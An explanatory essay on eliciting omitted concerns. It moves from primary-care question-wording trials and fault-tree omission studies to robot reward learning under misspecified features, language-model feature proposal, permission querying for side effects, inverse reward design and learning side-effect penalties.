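Sometimes people leave out a concern they already have in mind. A patient may go to the doctor with a cough and a worrying mole, describe the cough, and never find the right moment to mention the mole. In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (2007), Heritage, Robinson and colleagues tested whether a single question would help. Their trial included 20 family doctors and 224 patients in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania.

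Patients wrote down their concerns before the visit. Each doctor saw four patients as usual and then watched a training video. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions to ask later patients after hearing their main concern. One was "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" The other replaced "anything" with "something".

*Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary of the trial, reports that 37 per cent of patients with more than one concern left ordinary visits with a non-trivial concern that the doctor hadn't addressed. When doctors used the scripted questions, 90 per cent of these patients said yes to "something else" and 53 per cent said yes to "anything else". The "something" question eliminated 78 per cent of unmet concerns, which would reduce the 37 per cent to about 8. The results for "anything" did not differ significantly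 from those of ordinary visits. Neither question made the visits longer.

The wording matters because English speakers say "I have some pain" but "I don't have any pain", so a question containing "any" hints that the expected answer is no. This slight hint can make a difference because the patient has the mole in mind and is only deciding whether to mention it. A hint is much less use to someone who has forgotten the mole.

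The trial also found that neither question changed how often patients raised concerns they had not written down beforehand, which fits this explanation. Writing a list in the waiting room helps people remember what they came for. The forms may therefore have made the "something" question look more effective than it would be for people who have made no list, such as most office managers ordering lunch.

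A British trial found no such difference between "some" and "any". Leydon, Stuart and colleagues (2018), in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, recruited 21 general practitioners and 320 patients. They compared consultations in which the GP asked "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?", consultations in which "any" replaced "some", and ordinary consultations. The number of concerns discussed was very similar in all three groups.

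Neither question could improve much, because only nine of the 252 patients with complete records left without raising everything they had planned to raise. In about half of the recorded consultations without a scripted question, patients brought up another issue unprompted. The study doesn't refute the American trial, because it was a feasibility study that reported no significance tests, and "some other concerns" is a less natural phrase than "something else". But it suggests that the benefit of "something" depends on how many people are holding back.

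Leydon and colleagues also found that 51 of the 252 patients discussed something they hadn't planned to mention. The recordings suggest that doctors prompted some of these topics, since they often asked about a specific issue because they knew the patient's history or were looking at the notes.

What people mention also depends on when they are asked and what they are asked about. *Agenda-Setting Revisited* reports that doctors asked about further concerns in only 32 per cent of visits. It also found that questions like "Any other concerns?" were more likely than "Do you have any questions?" to bring up something for the doctor to deal with, especially early in the visit. Robinson and Heritage (2016), in *How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns*, studied 144 videotaped visits and found that questions about further concerns steer patients away from problems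 that a doctor has already diagnosed. Similarly, if the assistant asks the lunch manager "Anything else?" just after she has chosen the curry, she may think it is offering her a dessert.

### What a list hides

A list saves people the effort of recall, but they tend not to notice what is missing from it. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) demonstrated this with a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

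Other participants saw a tree with three of the branches removed. Leaving out a branch doesn't change how often car batteries fail, so these people should have moved the share of the missing branches to "all other problems".

| Branches removed | Estimate for "all other problems" with the full tree | What it should have become | What people estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 8% | 47% | 14% |
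| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 8% | 61% | 23% |

People transferred about a sixth of the missing probability in the first case and a little over a quarter in the second. Experienced mechanics did better but still transferred no more than about half.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible reasons people overlook causes missing from a list. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). The remaining categories may be ambiguous, so that people count a faulty starter under "battery". Or people may find the source credible and assume it includes everything important. Any of these could affect someone choosing from an assistant's options. The last is a particular concern with a fluent assistant, because a user who trusts it has less reason to wonder what it left out.

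Survey researchers have found that a list of suggested answers can crowd out other answers even when people are free to ignore it. In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked one group of Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. They offered another group four problems that people seldom name (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution) and said they could name a different one. About 2 per cent of the first group named one of the four, compared with 60 per cent of the second.

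This result suggests that "Other, please specify", which designers often add to make a list safe, may not do so. Schuman and Scott chose unpopular problems on purpose, so the effect would probably be smaller with a sensible list. But the author of a sensible list can also miss something obvious. Bond and colleagues wrote their first master list with help from former MBA students, and it left out a school's ranking. Several participants, who had written their own objectives before they saw the list, wrote in ranking, the diversity of the students and staff, and the support of alumni. The researchers added all three for the next study.

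### Matching the question to the omission

An assistant should therefore ask an open-ended question first, before anyone else's list can influence the concerns the user raises. Bond and colleagues likewise recommend, for decisions in general, that people consult a ready-made list only after they have thought independently and tried to double the length of their own.

How much each step helps depends on the state of the user's memory. If the manager has her colleague in mind but thinks the matter too trivial to mention, asking "Is there something else I should know about the people coming?" will probably be enough. It would also be enough if a language model that asks open-ended questions asked this one, provided it acted on the answer.

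If the manager has forgotten about smell, asking her for three more things may remind her. A checklist that includes "strong smells" is more likely to, but someone has to think of smell when writing it. Showing her the planned order doesn't require that. A lunch program that represents only cuisine and price can still display "fish curry with shrimp paste", and she can recognise that the dish will smell. Readers in the OPEN and GATE studies lowered their coverage ratings after seeing real examples, which is consistent with this, although neither study tested whether the examples led people to state new preferences. The order must also be shown in enough detail, because she couldn't spot the problem from "cheap Thai" alone.

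Finally, suppose the colleague developed her aversion last week and has told nobody. The manager can't recall it and would approve the curry if she saw it. If smell isn't on the assistant's checklist either, no question to the manager will uncover the aversion. The MBA and internship experiments can't detect this kind of omission, because their figure of slightly more than half covers only objectives on the master list. It leaves out anything that neither the student nor the list's writers had thought of.

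## The robot arm that notices it cannot explain a correction

The office manager may spot the smelly curry if she sees the order before it goes out. A robot that works beside a person similarly shows its plan by carrying it out, and the person can object by pushing the arm. OPEN's readers could only answer A or B, but a person can push in any direction, including one the robot's features don't account for.

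*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that carries a cup of coffee across a table. The robot's features include the cup's height above the table but not its distance from the person nearby. She pushes the arm away from her body, which also happens to lower the cup. The usual learning methods treated every push as evidence about the listed features, so the robot would start carrying the cup lower but still pass too close to her.

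Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses with one another, so it can't show that all of them are wrong. Bobu and colleagues wanted the robot to detect that case too. A longer journal paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), extended the method from pushes to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task.

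### The rationality parameter

As OPEN does with articles, the robot describes a movement x by its features, Φ(x), and a hypothesis is one complete set of weights, θ. The cost of a movement is θ·Φ(x), and the robot plans the movement with the lowest cost. The model of the person is

P(x | θ, β) = e^(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ e^(−β θ·Φ(x′))

where the sum covers all the movements x′ that the person could have made. In practice, the researchers used a sample of 1,500. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person chooses low-cost movements. If β is 0, she moves at random. If it is very large, she almost always picks the cheapest movement.

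Researchers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it together with θ to see how well each hypothesis explains what the person did. They kept the length of θ at 1 because doubling θ and halving β gives the same predictions, so β would otherwise have no fixed meaning.

Suppose a person can choose from three routes for a cup. One stays low over the tabletop, one goes around the laptop, and one keeps well away from her body. The robot has two hypotheses, that she wants the cup low and that she wants it away from the laptop. Under each hypothesis, the matching route has a penalty of 0 and the other two have a penalty of 1. The table shows how probable her demonstration is.

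| Route she demonstrates | Hypothesis | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low over the table | Wants the cup low | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Low over the table | Wants it away from the laptop | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Away from her body | Wants the cup low | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Away from her body | Wants it away from the laptop | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

When she keeps the cup low, one hypothesis fits well with a high β. When she keeps it away from her body, both hypotheses fit best with β = 0, so the robot's best explanation is that she moved at random. A low β under a single hypothesis shows only that this hypothesis is poor, but Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot raise a flag when β is low under all of them, because this suggests that the right one is missing.

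A low β also limits the damage. At β = 0, every hypothesis gives the demonstration the same probability, so the robot's beliefs about θ don't change. The lunch program's beliefs didn't change either when the manager mentioned strong smells, but it had no record that it had failed to account for her remark, whereas the robot has its estimate of β.

### One explained push and one unexplained push

The full calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so the researchers found a shortcut. They assumed that people don't waste effort. The robot measures how the push u changed the features it represents, then works out the gentlest push u* that would have had the same effect on them. The 2018 estimate is

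β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of directions in which the person can push and ‖u‖² is the squared strength of the push. The larger the wasted effort, the lower the estimate.

Suppose a person can push down and sideways, so k is 2. Height is the only feature, and each unit of downward force lowers the cup by one unit.

| | She wants the cup lower | She wants the cup away from her |
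|---|---|---|
| Downward force | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sideways force | 0.5 | 2 |
| Squared strength of her push | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Squared strength of the gentlest push that lowers the cup as much | 4 | 0.25 |
| Wasted effort | 0.25 | 4 |
| Estimated β | 4 | 0.25 |

The pushes are equally strong, but the second is a very inefficient way of lowering the cup, so she probably wanted something else.

The robot then needs to know how low is too low. The researchers collected pushes for which they knew whether the robot represented the feature that the person meant to correct. From these they estimated the probability, p, that a push with a given β̂ is one the robot can explain. The usual update changes the weight by −α × Δ, where Δ is the change in the feature and α sets the size of the step. The new update multiplies that change by a fraction w between 0 and 1. With one feature,

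w = A / (A + B), where A = p × e^(−θ′Δ) and B = (1 − p) × √(ν/π) × e^(−νΔ²)

Here θ′ is the new weight, and ν sets how closely unexplained pushes cluster around zero change in the feature. Because θ′ appears on both sides of the equation, a computer has to solve for it numerically.

Suppose p is 0.9 for the first push and 0.1 for the second, α is 0.5, ν is 1 and the weight on height starts at 0. The first push raises the weight to 1.00 under both methods. The second raises it to 0.25 under the usual method but only to 0.05 under the new one. With the new method, the robot has mostly avoided learning that she wants the cup lower, but it has not learned to keep away from her.

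Bobu and colleagues suggest several uses for a low estimate. A robot working with a person could stop and ask for clarification, though it can't name the feature it should ask about. An assistive robot could instead dismiss the push and carry on. This protects the weights it has already learned, but the robot then ignores the person exactly when she objects to something its designers overlooked.

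### What happened with real people

The researchers first tested the estimate on recorded pushes. They asked twelve people to push a seven-joint JACO arm as it carried a cup, to correct the cup's height, its tilt or its distance from the person. The arm did not learn during these trials. Afterwards, the researchers recalculated β̂ as if the robot had represented different subsets of these features, so the same push could count as explained in one calculation and unexplained in another. The estimates were significantly higher for explained pushes and close to zero for unexplained ones. The unexplained pushes still changed the other features noticeably, so the usual method would have learned from them.

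Next, 12 people who had never used the arm tried to correct it while it was learning. The arm carried a cup to the table, either too high or at the wrong angle. For each fault, the researchers ran one task in which the robot represented the relevant feature and one in which it did not. Participants saw the faulty and correct movements, and each participant used both learning methods in random order.

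The researchers measured regret, here the difference between the features of the ideal movement and those of the robot's actual movement. Regret was about the same for both methods when the robot represented the relevant feature, but significantly lower with the new method when it did not.

In the survey, participants reported significantly less unintended learning with the new method, including less need to undo their own corrections. They did not rate it significantly better at understanding or completing the task. This makes sense because a robot that learns nothing from a push meant to correct the cup's angle will keep holding the cup at the wrong angle. The 2020 paper reports the same user study, so the evidence from live corrections comes from a single group of 12 people.

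The calibration is also a weakness. To estimate p, the researchers needed labelled examples of pushes about missing features, which they could get because they had chosen which features to leave out. Nobody can collect labelled pushes about a feature that no one has thought of, and such pushes may be less distinctive than the ones in the experiment.

The 2020 paper adds a test with demonstrations. Twelve people moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot represented the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop.

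| What people tried to do | Did the robot represent it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β for the right weights in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their bodies | No | Low β under every hypothesis |
| Keep the cup away from their bodies, from another starting position | No | Low β for some demonstrations, but high β for "avoid the laptop" for others |
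| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 together |

A serious limit is that the robot can fail to notice a missing feature when that feature is correlated with a listed one. When the starting position changed, some people's routes avoided both their bodies and the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop.

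### Clumsy people and missing features

A low estimate doesn't always mean a feature is missing. Someone who wants the cup lower but pushes mostly sideways, perhaps because she is reaching across the table, would also produce a β̂ of 0.25. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a robot that lacks a feature from one that has a poor model of how people choose their movements.

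A robot may also make the opposite mistake, explaining a push fairly well with the wrong feature and treating the remaining mismatch as noise. This becomes more likely as the hypothesis space grows, since a larger space is more likely to contain a hypothesis that fits by accident. Adding features, as Milli and colleagues recommended, can therefore make it harder to detect any that are still missing.

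More input helps with both problems, provided it is varied. One person's clumsy errors will probably vary in direction from day to day, while a missing feature should bias their input the same way each time. In the table task, 12 demonstrations were enough to identify the right weights. In the task with the correlated routes, pooling all 12 made the robot less confident that people were avoiding the laptop, although that remained its leading explanation.

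The people in the table task may have been measuring closeness to the table differently from the robot, rather than moving the cup clumsily. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the route, so the best score came from lowering the cup almost straight down and then sliding it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which is a natural way to bring a cup "close to the table".

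Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, treat this as part of a wider mismatch. A person and a robot observe the same scene through different senses, and each reduces it to the aspects that matter for the task. The robot interprets a demonstration through its own representation, although the person produced it using hers. Bobu and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to assume that the two will match naturally, and they define their alignment as

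alignment = −min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ × (number of dimensions in φ_R)

φ_R is the robot's representation, φ_H is the person's, and the sum covers all possible situations. F is a table of numbers that converts the robot's features into the person's by weighted sums. The first term measures the error that remains after the best conversion. The second term penalises extra features, which could lead the robot to learn accidental patterns, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

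For example, suppose a person cares about height and distance from her body, each either 0 or 1, while the robot represents only height. The best conversion estimates distance as half the height, and the squared errors over the four possible situations add up to 1.5. If the robot also represented distance, the error would be zero, so the extra feature improves alignment as long as λ is less than 1.5. But if the robot saw only situations in which height and distance were equal, it could predict distance perfectly from height, and the feature would appear unnecessary, just as distance from the body did when people's routes also avoided the laptop.

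This formula defines alignment but doesn't provide a practical test, because nobody can observe a person's φ_H directly. After reviewing more than 100 papers, Bobu and colleagues concluded that more structured representations improve alignment but always require more human effort.

### Teaching the feature by hand

In the method above, a low β only makes the robot learn less. The robot in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* uses the same signal to begin learning a new feature. If β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person for "feature traces", which are movements from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot about distance from a laptop, a person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance.

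A neural network then learns to give every position a value between 0 and 1 by comparing pairs of positions, since the earlier position in a trace should have more of the feature than the later one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that one position has more of the feature than another, with the feature's value in place of an article's appeal. Each position can be paired with every later one, so a trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, gives 741 comparisons. The training data also treats the starting positions of different traces as having equal amounts of the feature, and likewise the end positions.

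The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then returns to the push it couldn't explain and updates the weight. This zero is only a starting estimate, unlike the zero weight of an eleventh topic in OPEN.

The researchers compared this method with one that learns a reward, a numerical score for the robot's behaviour, directly from full demonstrations. In three tasks on a real arm, each with one unknown feature, the rewards learned through feature traces were more accurate at every amount of data tested. In a second study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. The resulting rewards were also better than those learned from demonstrations, even though an expert had given the demonstrations on the real arm.

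This shows that people can teach a feature once they know what it is. The researchers told the participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether someone who pushes the arm on instinct could work out what bothered her and then demonstrate it. According to the paper, a feature such as comfort may also be too abstract to teach this way.

The robot is also limited by what it measures. The network in the main experiments learned from 27 numbers describing the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects and the orientation of its hand. Accidental correlations made it hard to learn from positions and orientations together, so the researchers trained each feature on either positions or orientations, which requires someone to know which matters. If a person pushes the arm away because its motor is noisy, she can't teach the robot about noise, and at best it will learn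 to keep its distance.

In later work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) adds a setting in which the person teaches each feature separately before demonstrating the whole task. The robot doesn't have to notice that a feature is missing, but the person has to think of every feature herself. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) presents a method that needs no list of features because it learns a reward directly from the robot's states. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses images instead of hand-defined features and simple measurements such as positions, and uses people's preferences to adjust how the robot represents what it sees.

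### Asking a language model what is missing

A language model can also propose the missing feature, so the person doesn't have to teach it. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng and colleagues present ALGAE, which has GPT-4o compare a demonstration with the robot's best attempt, then name and code one new feature. The robot learns new weights and plans again. If its movement still differs too much from the demonstration, ALGAE repeats the process to add another feature.

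The researchers tested ALGAE on a simulated arm carrying coffee, with one feature missing in each test. They compared it with two methods in which the language model received no demonstration. In one, the model listed features and the robot learned their weights from demonstrations. In the other, the model supplied both. The scores below are from tests where the relevant object had moved since training. A score of 1 means the best possible movement and 0 the worst.

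| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model lists the features | Model lists the features and weights | Random movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Keeping the cup upright | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Distance from the person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

The comparison between movements helped most with the laptop. It made no difference for distance from the person, the feature that the robot lacked in the 2018 example. When the destination changed instead, ALGAE scored 0.66 on that feature, against 0.67 for the model that supplied features and weights on its own. These differences are small, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

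ALGAE also did better than the language model alone on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Spot had to approach a watering can, water a plant and carry a wet rag past a textbook. ALGAE's advantage was larger than in simulation. Real rooms contain more objects, and without a demonstration to explain, the language model tended to include features for all of them.

The tests provide less evidence about whether a robot can notice a missing feature than about whether it can name one. The researchers used the true features, including the missing one, to decide whether the robot's movement was close enough to the demonstration. A robot in someone's kitchen wouldn't have the full set of features. Peng and colleagues suggest that ideally a person would judge whether the robot is doing what she wants, but they didn't test this.

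ALGAE can also name only what the language model treats as plausible, and the researchers acknowledge that it works only when the model's assumptions match what the person wants. The prompt for the arm also tells the model to choose something that can be calculated from the robot's position and the visible objects, such as a cup's distance from a laptop, which excludes the smell of the cup's contents. A person with an unusual concern may therefore do better with feature traces, as long as the robot can measure something related to that concern.

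### Naming a neglected feature

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own rationality parameter, βᵢ. The probability of a movement is then proportional to e^(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ), where the sum is over the features and θ now measures reward instead of cost. If βᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations give almost no information about θᵢ, because any value of the weight predicts nearly the same behaviour. The person may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup level. More demonstrations of the same kind won't settle which, so the robot asks about a feature that varies widely.

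The robot chooses the feature from a list, which a language model can shorten first. In one simulation, GPT-5.2 cut eight features to those a typical person would consider necessary for the task. This avoids pointless questions about a fork or an apple, but it could remove an unusual concern before the robot can ask about it.

The researchers tested the questions with 12 people and a real Franka arm. Before participants gave new demonstrations, the robot provided no guidance, showed how it currently behaved, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. The reward worsened by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its behaviour. Part of this advantage depends on the learning method, which gave extra weight to the named feature and could do so only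 when the robot had told people what to attend to.

People who watched the robot make a mistake gave no better demonstrations than people who had seen nothing, which complicates the idea of showing the manager her lunch order. But the participants already knew all four aims of the task, so the study tested whether they could turn what they saw into a useful demonstration, not whether seeing it reminded them of a forgotten concern. The manager also has an easier job, since she only has to say "not the curry". And the robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could find the gap.

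### When nobody pushes

In the 2020 method for corrections, the robot estimates β only when it senses a force on the arm. If nobody pushes, it keeps its current weights and carries on. The method assumes that a person won't usually intervene when the robot is doing well, so it can't distinguish silence from approval. But the person may be out of the room, may not have noticed the problem, or may feel awkward about pushing a robot.

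Feature traces have the same weakness when the robot asks for them only after a push it can't explain. ALGAE needs a demonstration that differs from the robot's plan in a way the available measurements can reveal. A system that runs experiments can look for results that its theory doesn't fit, but a robot that carries coffee has to wait for someone to object. If its cups leave rings on the table and nobody comments, the robot gets the same input as if the table were spotless.

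## Asking permission for side effects: what the guarantee covers

A robot that waits for someone to object may leave rings on a table for months. It could instead ask before it changes anything. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that does this. Its user gives it a goal, but she often lacks the time, patience or foresight to list everything it should leave alone. The robot knows how its actions will change the house but not which changes she would mind, and it can ask about only a few. Researchers call the unwanted changes negative side effects.

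### Free, locked and unknown features

The robot describes the house as a list of features, such as its own position, whether each door is open and whether the carpet is clean. A state is one complete set of values for that list, and the robot's model predicts how each action changes the state. The technical name for such a model is a factored Markov decision process. The robot sorts the features into three groups:

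- Free features, which it may change, such as its own position.
- Locked features, which it must never change, such as the position of a priceless vase.
- Unknown features, which the user may or may not want left alone.

The robot treats an unknown feature as locked until the user gives permission to change it. It plans by choosing x(s, a), the expected number of times it will take action a in state s, to maximize the total reward, Σ x(s, a) r(s, a). These values must be consistent with the model's predictions, and x(s, a) must be zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

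In the paper's example, the robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. It doesn't know whether it may dirty a carpet, move any of three boxes or open certain doors. Four plans matter, listed here from quickest to slowest:

| Plan | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | Carpet |
| Move box 1 and go through door 2 | Box 1, door 2 |
| Move box 2 and go through door 2 | Box 2, door 2 |
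| Walk around the boxes and go through door 2 | Door 2 |

The robot finds these plans by locking features a few at a time. With nothing locked, the best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is worth asking about. With the carpet locked, the best plan moves box 1 and opens door 2, which adds two more features to ask about, and so on. No combination of permissions would make the robot touch box 3 or door 3, so it never asks about them.

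Each of the four features can be locked or free, which makes 16 combinations, but the robot has to plan for only five. It can skip the case where only box 1 is locked, for example, because the best plan crosses the carpet anyway. Zhang and colleagues prove that this shortcut still finds every plan that would be best under some set of permissions.

### The question with the smallest worst-case loss

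The paper gives no lengths for the four routes, so suppose they take 6, 9, 10 and 14 steps. Suppose also that the user has already agreed to door 2 being opened, which makes the 14-step route safe, and that the robot may ask about one more feature.

The regret of a question is how much worse off the robot could end up by asking it than by asking the best alternative. The robot calculates this regret for the least favourable preferences the user might have.

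| Question | Least favourable case | Steps taken | Steps after the best alternative question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I dirty the carpet? | She minds the carpet but not box 1 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| May I move box 1? | She minds box 1 but not the carpet | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| May I move box 2? | She minds box 2 but not the carpet | 14 | 6 | 8 |

The robot asks about the carpet because that question has the smallest worst-case regret of the three, 5, which makes it the minimax-regret question. If the robot could ask about two features, it would choose the carpet and box 1, with a worst-case regret of 4.

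Unlike value of information, this rule needs no probabilities. That is convenient in an unfamiliar house, but the rule can ask for a permission the user is unlikely to give. If nine users in ten minded a dirty carpet and half minded a moved box, asking about the carpet would save 0.8 steps on average, while asking about box 1 would save 2.5.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method in a simulated 6-by-6 room with ten randomly placed carpets and a safe route around the edge. Over 1,500 trials, it found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and found them faster. Its advantage over a greedy rule was largest when the robot could ask about four features out of ten relevant ones. The score was the regret, calculated from the listed carpets, so the test couldn't reveal a missing feature.

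The 2018 method looks for improvements on a plan that is already safe. Its sequel, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), covers a robot that starts without a known safe plan. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or establishes that none exists. Suppose there are two routes to the switch. Both cross a hall carpet, which the user will allow with probability 0.5, and each also requires a different second permission, which the user will grant with probability 0.6. A robot that starts with the likelier permissions asks 2.24 questions on average. One that starts with the carpet asks 1.7, because a single "no" rules out both routes.

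### A jigsaw on a cluttered table

The robot's plan never enters a state where a listed feature has changed without permission, provided that the model predicts the robot's actions correctly, the user answers correctly, and the robot hasn't wrongly classified any feature as free to change. A poorly chosen question may leave the robot with a slow route, but it can't make the route unsafe, because the restriction applies to the final plan whatever the robot asked.

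The guarantee covers the listed features. Zhang and colleagues assumed in 2018 that the robot knows the complete model, and in 2020 that someone gives it a set of features the user also understands.

Suppose the room contains a table with a half-finished jigsaw, and the robot's list has one feature for the table's surface, with the values "clear" and "cluttered". The quickest plan sweeps the pieces into a heap to make room for a box. The table is cluttered both before and after, so the plan changes no unknown feature. If no other good plan clears the table, the robot doesn't ask about its surface. Even if the user had locked that feature, the robot could obey her and still ruin the jigsaw.

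Let d(w) be the robot's description of the actual world w. The guarantee is that the locked and unknown parts of d(w) stay constant. If two different worlds have the same description, the guarantee doesn't prevent the robot from changing one into the other.

The robot therefore treats a listed feature as locked until it learns otherwise, but acts as though every unlisted feature were free.

A question about a listed feature can sometimes protect an unlisted one. Zhang and colleagues mention that an open door might let the cat escape. Even if the cat isn't on the robot's list, a user who is asked "May I leave door 2 open?" may remember it and refuse, much as the office manager might recognise the problem on seeing "fish curry with shrimp paste". But this works only if the door is on the list and one of the robot's good plans would open it.

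### Lava that the designer forgot

A robot can sometimes be careful about something its designer never considered. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward favours short routes and penalises grass. When the robot goes to work, it meets lava, which the reward doesn't score sensibly.

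The robot's usual mistake is to take the score literally. Inverse reward design treats it as evidence of what Alice wants, collected in the places she had in mind. If w̃ is the set of weights she wrote and w is the set she really wants, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ e^(β w·φ̃)

where φ̃ lists the average features of the routes that w̃ produces in training, and β measures how good Alice is at writing scores. The training ground has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero. Every possible weight on lava therefore explains Alice's score equally well, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

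Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each square of dirt it crosses and considers −10, 0 and +10 as possible values for a square of lava. A short route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses eight of dirt. The short route scores −3 on average but −13 in the worst case, while the detour always scores −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case, so it takes the detour.

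The tests used simulated maps with no lava in training and 5 per cent lava afterwards. In the simpler tests, the robot had a feature for lava whose weight Alice had no reason to set. In the harder ones, it had no such feature and instead received 50 numbers for each square, whose typical values depended on the terrain. Alice's score was based only on examples of dirt, grass and the target. The robot still avoided lava, because lava gave different readings from the other terrains and Alice's score left the value of lava's readings uncertain.

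It did worse when Alice first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of those labels, so lava sometimes looked like the target.

The jigsaw is an extreme version of that result. If the robot's features for an intact jigsaw, φ(a), equal those for a heap of pieces, φ(b), then w·φ(a) = w·φ(b) for every possible w. The robot can be completely uncertain about w and still be sure that the two outcomes are equally good, so planning for the worst case gives it no reason to leave the jigsaw intact. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that the method can't work well unless the possible scores include something close to the true one. Their example describes terrain only by its colour, with a score that is a weighted sum of red, green and blue.

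The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises. It treats a pot of gold that never appeared in training as if it were as risky as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important here, and a robot that is uncertain about a new terrain can at least ask about it.

### Learning what the model left out

Real machines cause side effects that their designers didn't list. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) describe two cases in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house, and another in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. They also point out that a robot may observe a change, such as a scratch on the wall, without recognising that anyone minds.

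A later paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), describes a robot that starts with no knowledge of side effects and learns a penalty for them after deployment. The robot puts its task first but accepts a limited loss of performance, called slack, to reduce the penalty. The researchers compared several sources of information.

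| Source | What the robot receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for an action | People can't easily supply exact numbers |
| Approval | A yes or no for an action | A strict yes or no doesn't show how bad the effect is |
| Corrections | A better action when the person interrupts | Someone has to watch constantly |
| Demonstrations | A person's own way of doing the task | No information about places the person didn't go |
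| Exploration | Penalties that it meets by trying actions | It may do damage, or need a simulator that already contains the penalties |

The tests used 15-by-15 grids. In one task, a robot pushed a box to a goal and could dirty a rug. In the other, a car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. Corrections needed the fewest examples. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the damage after 500 queries. Demonstrations didn't always minimise it, however many the robot received.

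The robot applies the penalty to new situations by training a random forest, a standard method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The box-pushing robot learned from just two features, whether it was pushing the box and which of three kinds of surface it was on, which give only six combinations. A penalty learned on one patch of rug therefore applies to every other patch, which is useful but easy generalisation. Saisubramanian and colleagues report no separate test on a kind of surface missing from the feedback.

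They did test what happens when the robot's description lacks the relevant feature. Without the surface type, the box-pushing robot could learn only from whether it was pushing the box, and it became worse at avoiding damage. Suppose one push in five crosses a rug and brings a 10-point penalty. The robot's best single prediction is then a 2-point penalty for every push, which gives it no reason to go around the rug. The feedback looks contradictory, since the same description sometimes brings a penalty and sometimes doesn't. A designer could treat such contradictions as a sign that a feature is missing, as the robot arm does with pushes it can't explain.

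People can also change the room instead of the robot. In a second set of simulations, a helper watched the robot's routes and chose from 24 modifications, such as putting a protective sheet over the rug. After seeing at most five routes, it found a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's plan, even though the robot had no feature for the rug. In our example, the user could move the jigsaw to another room if she foresees the danger.

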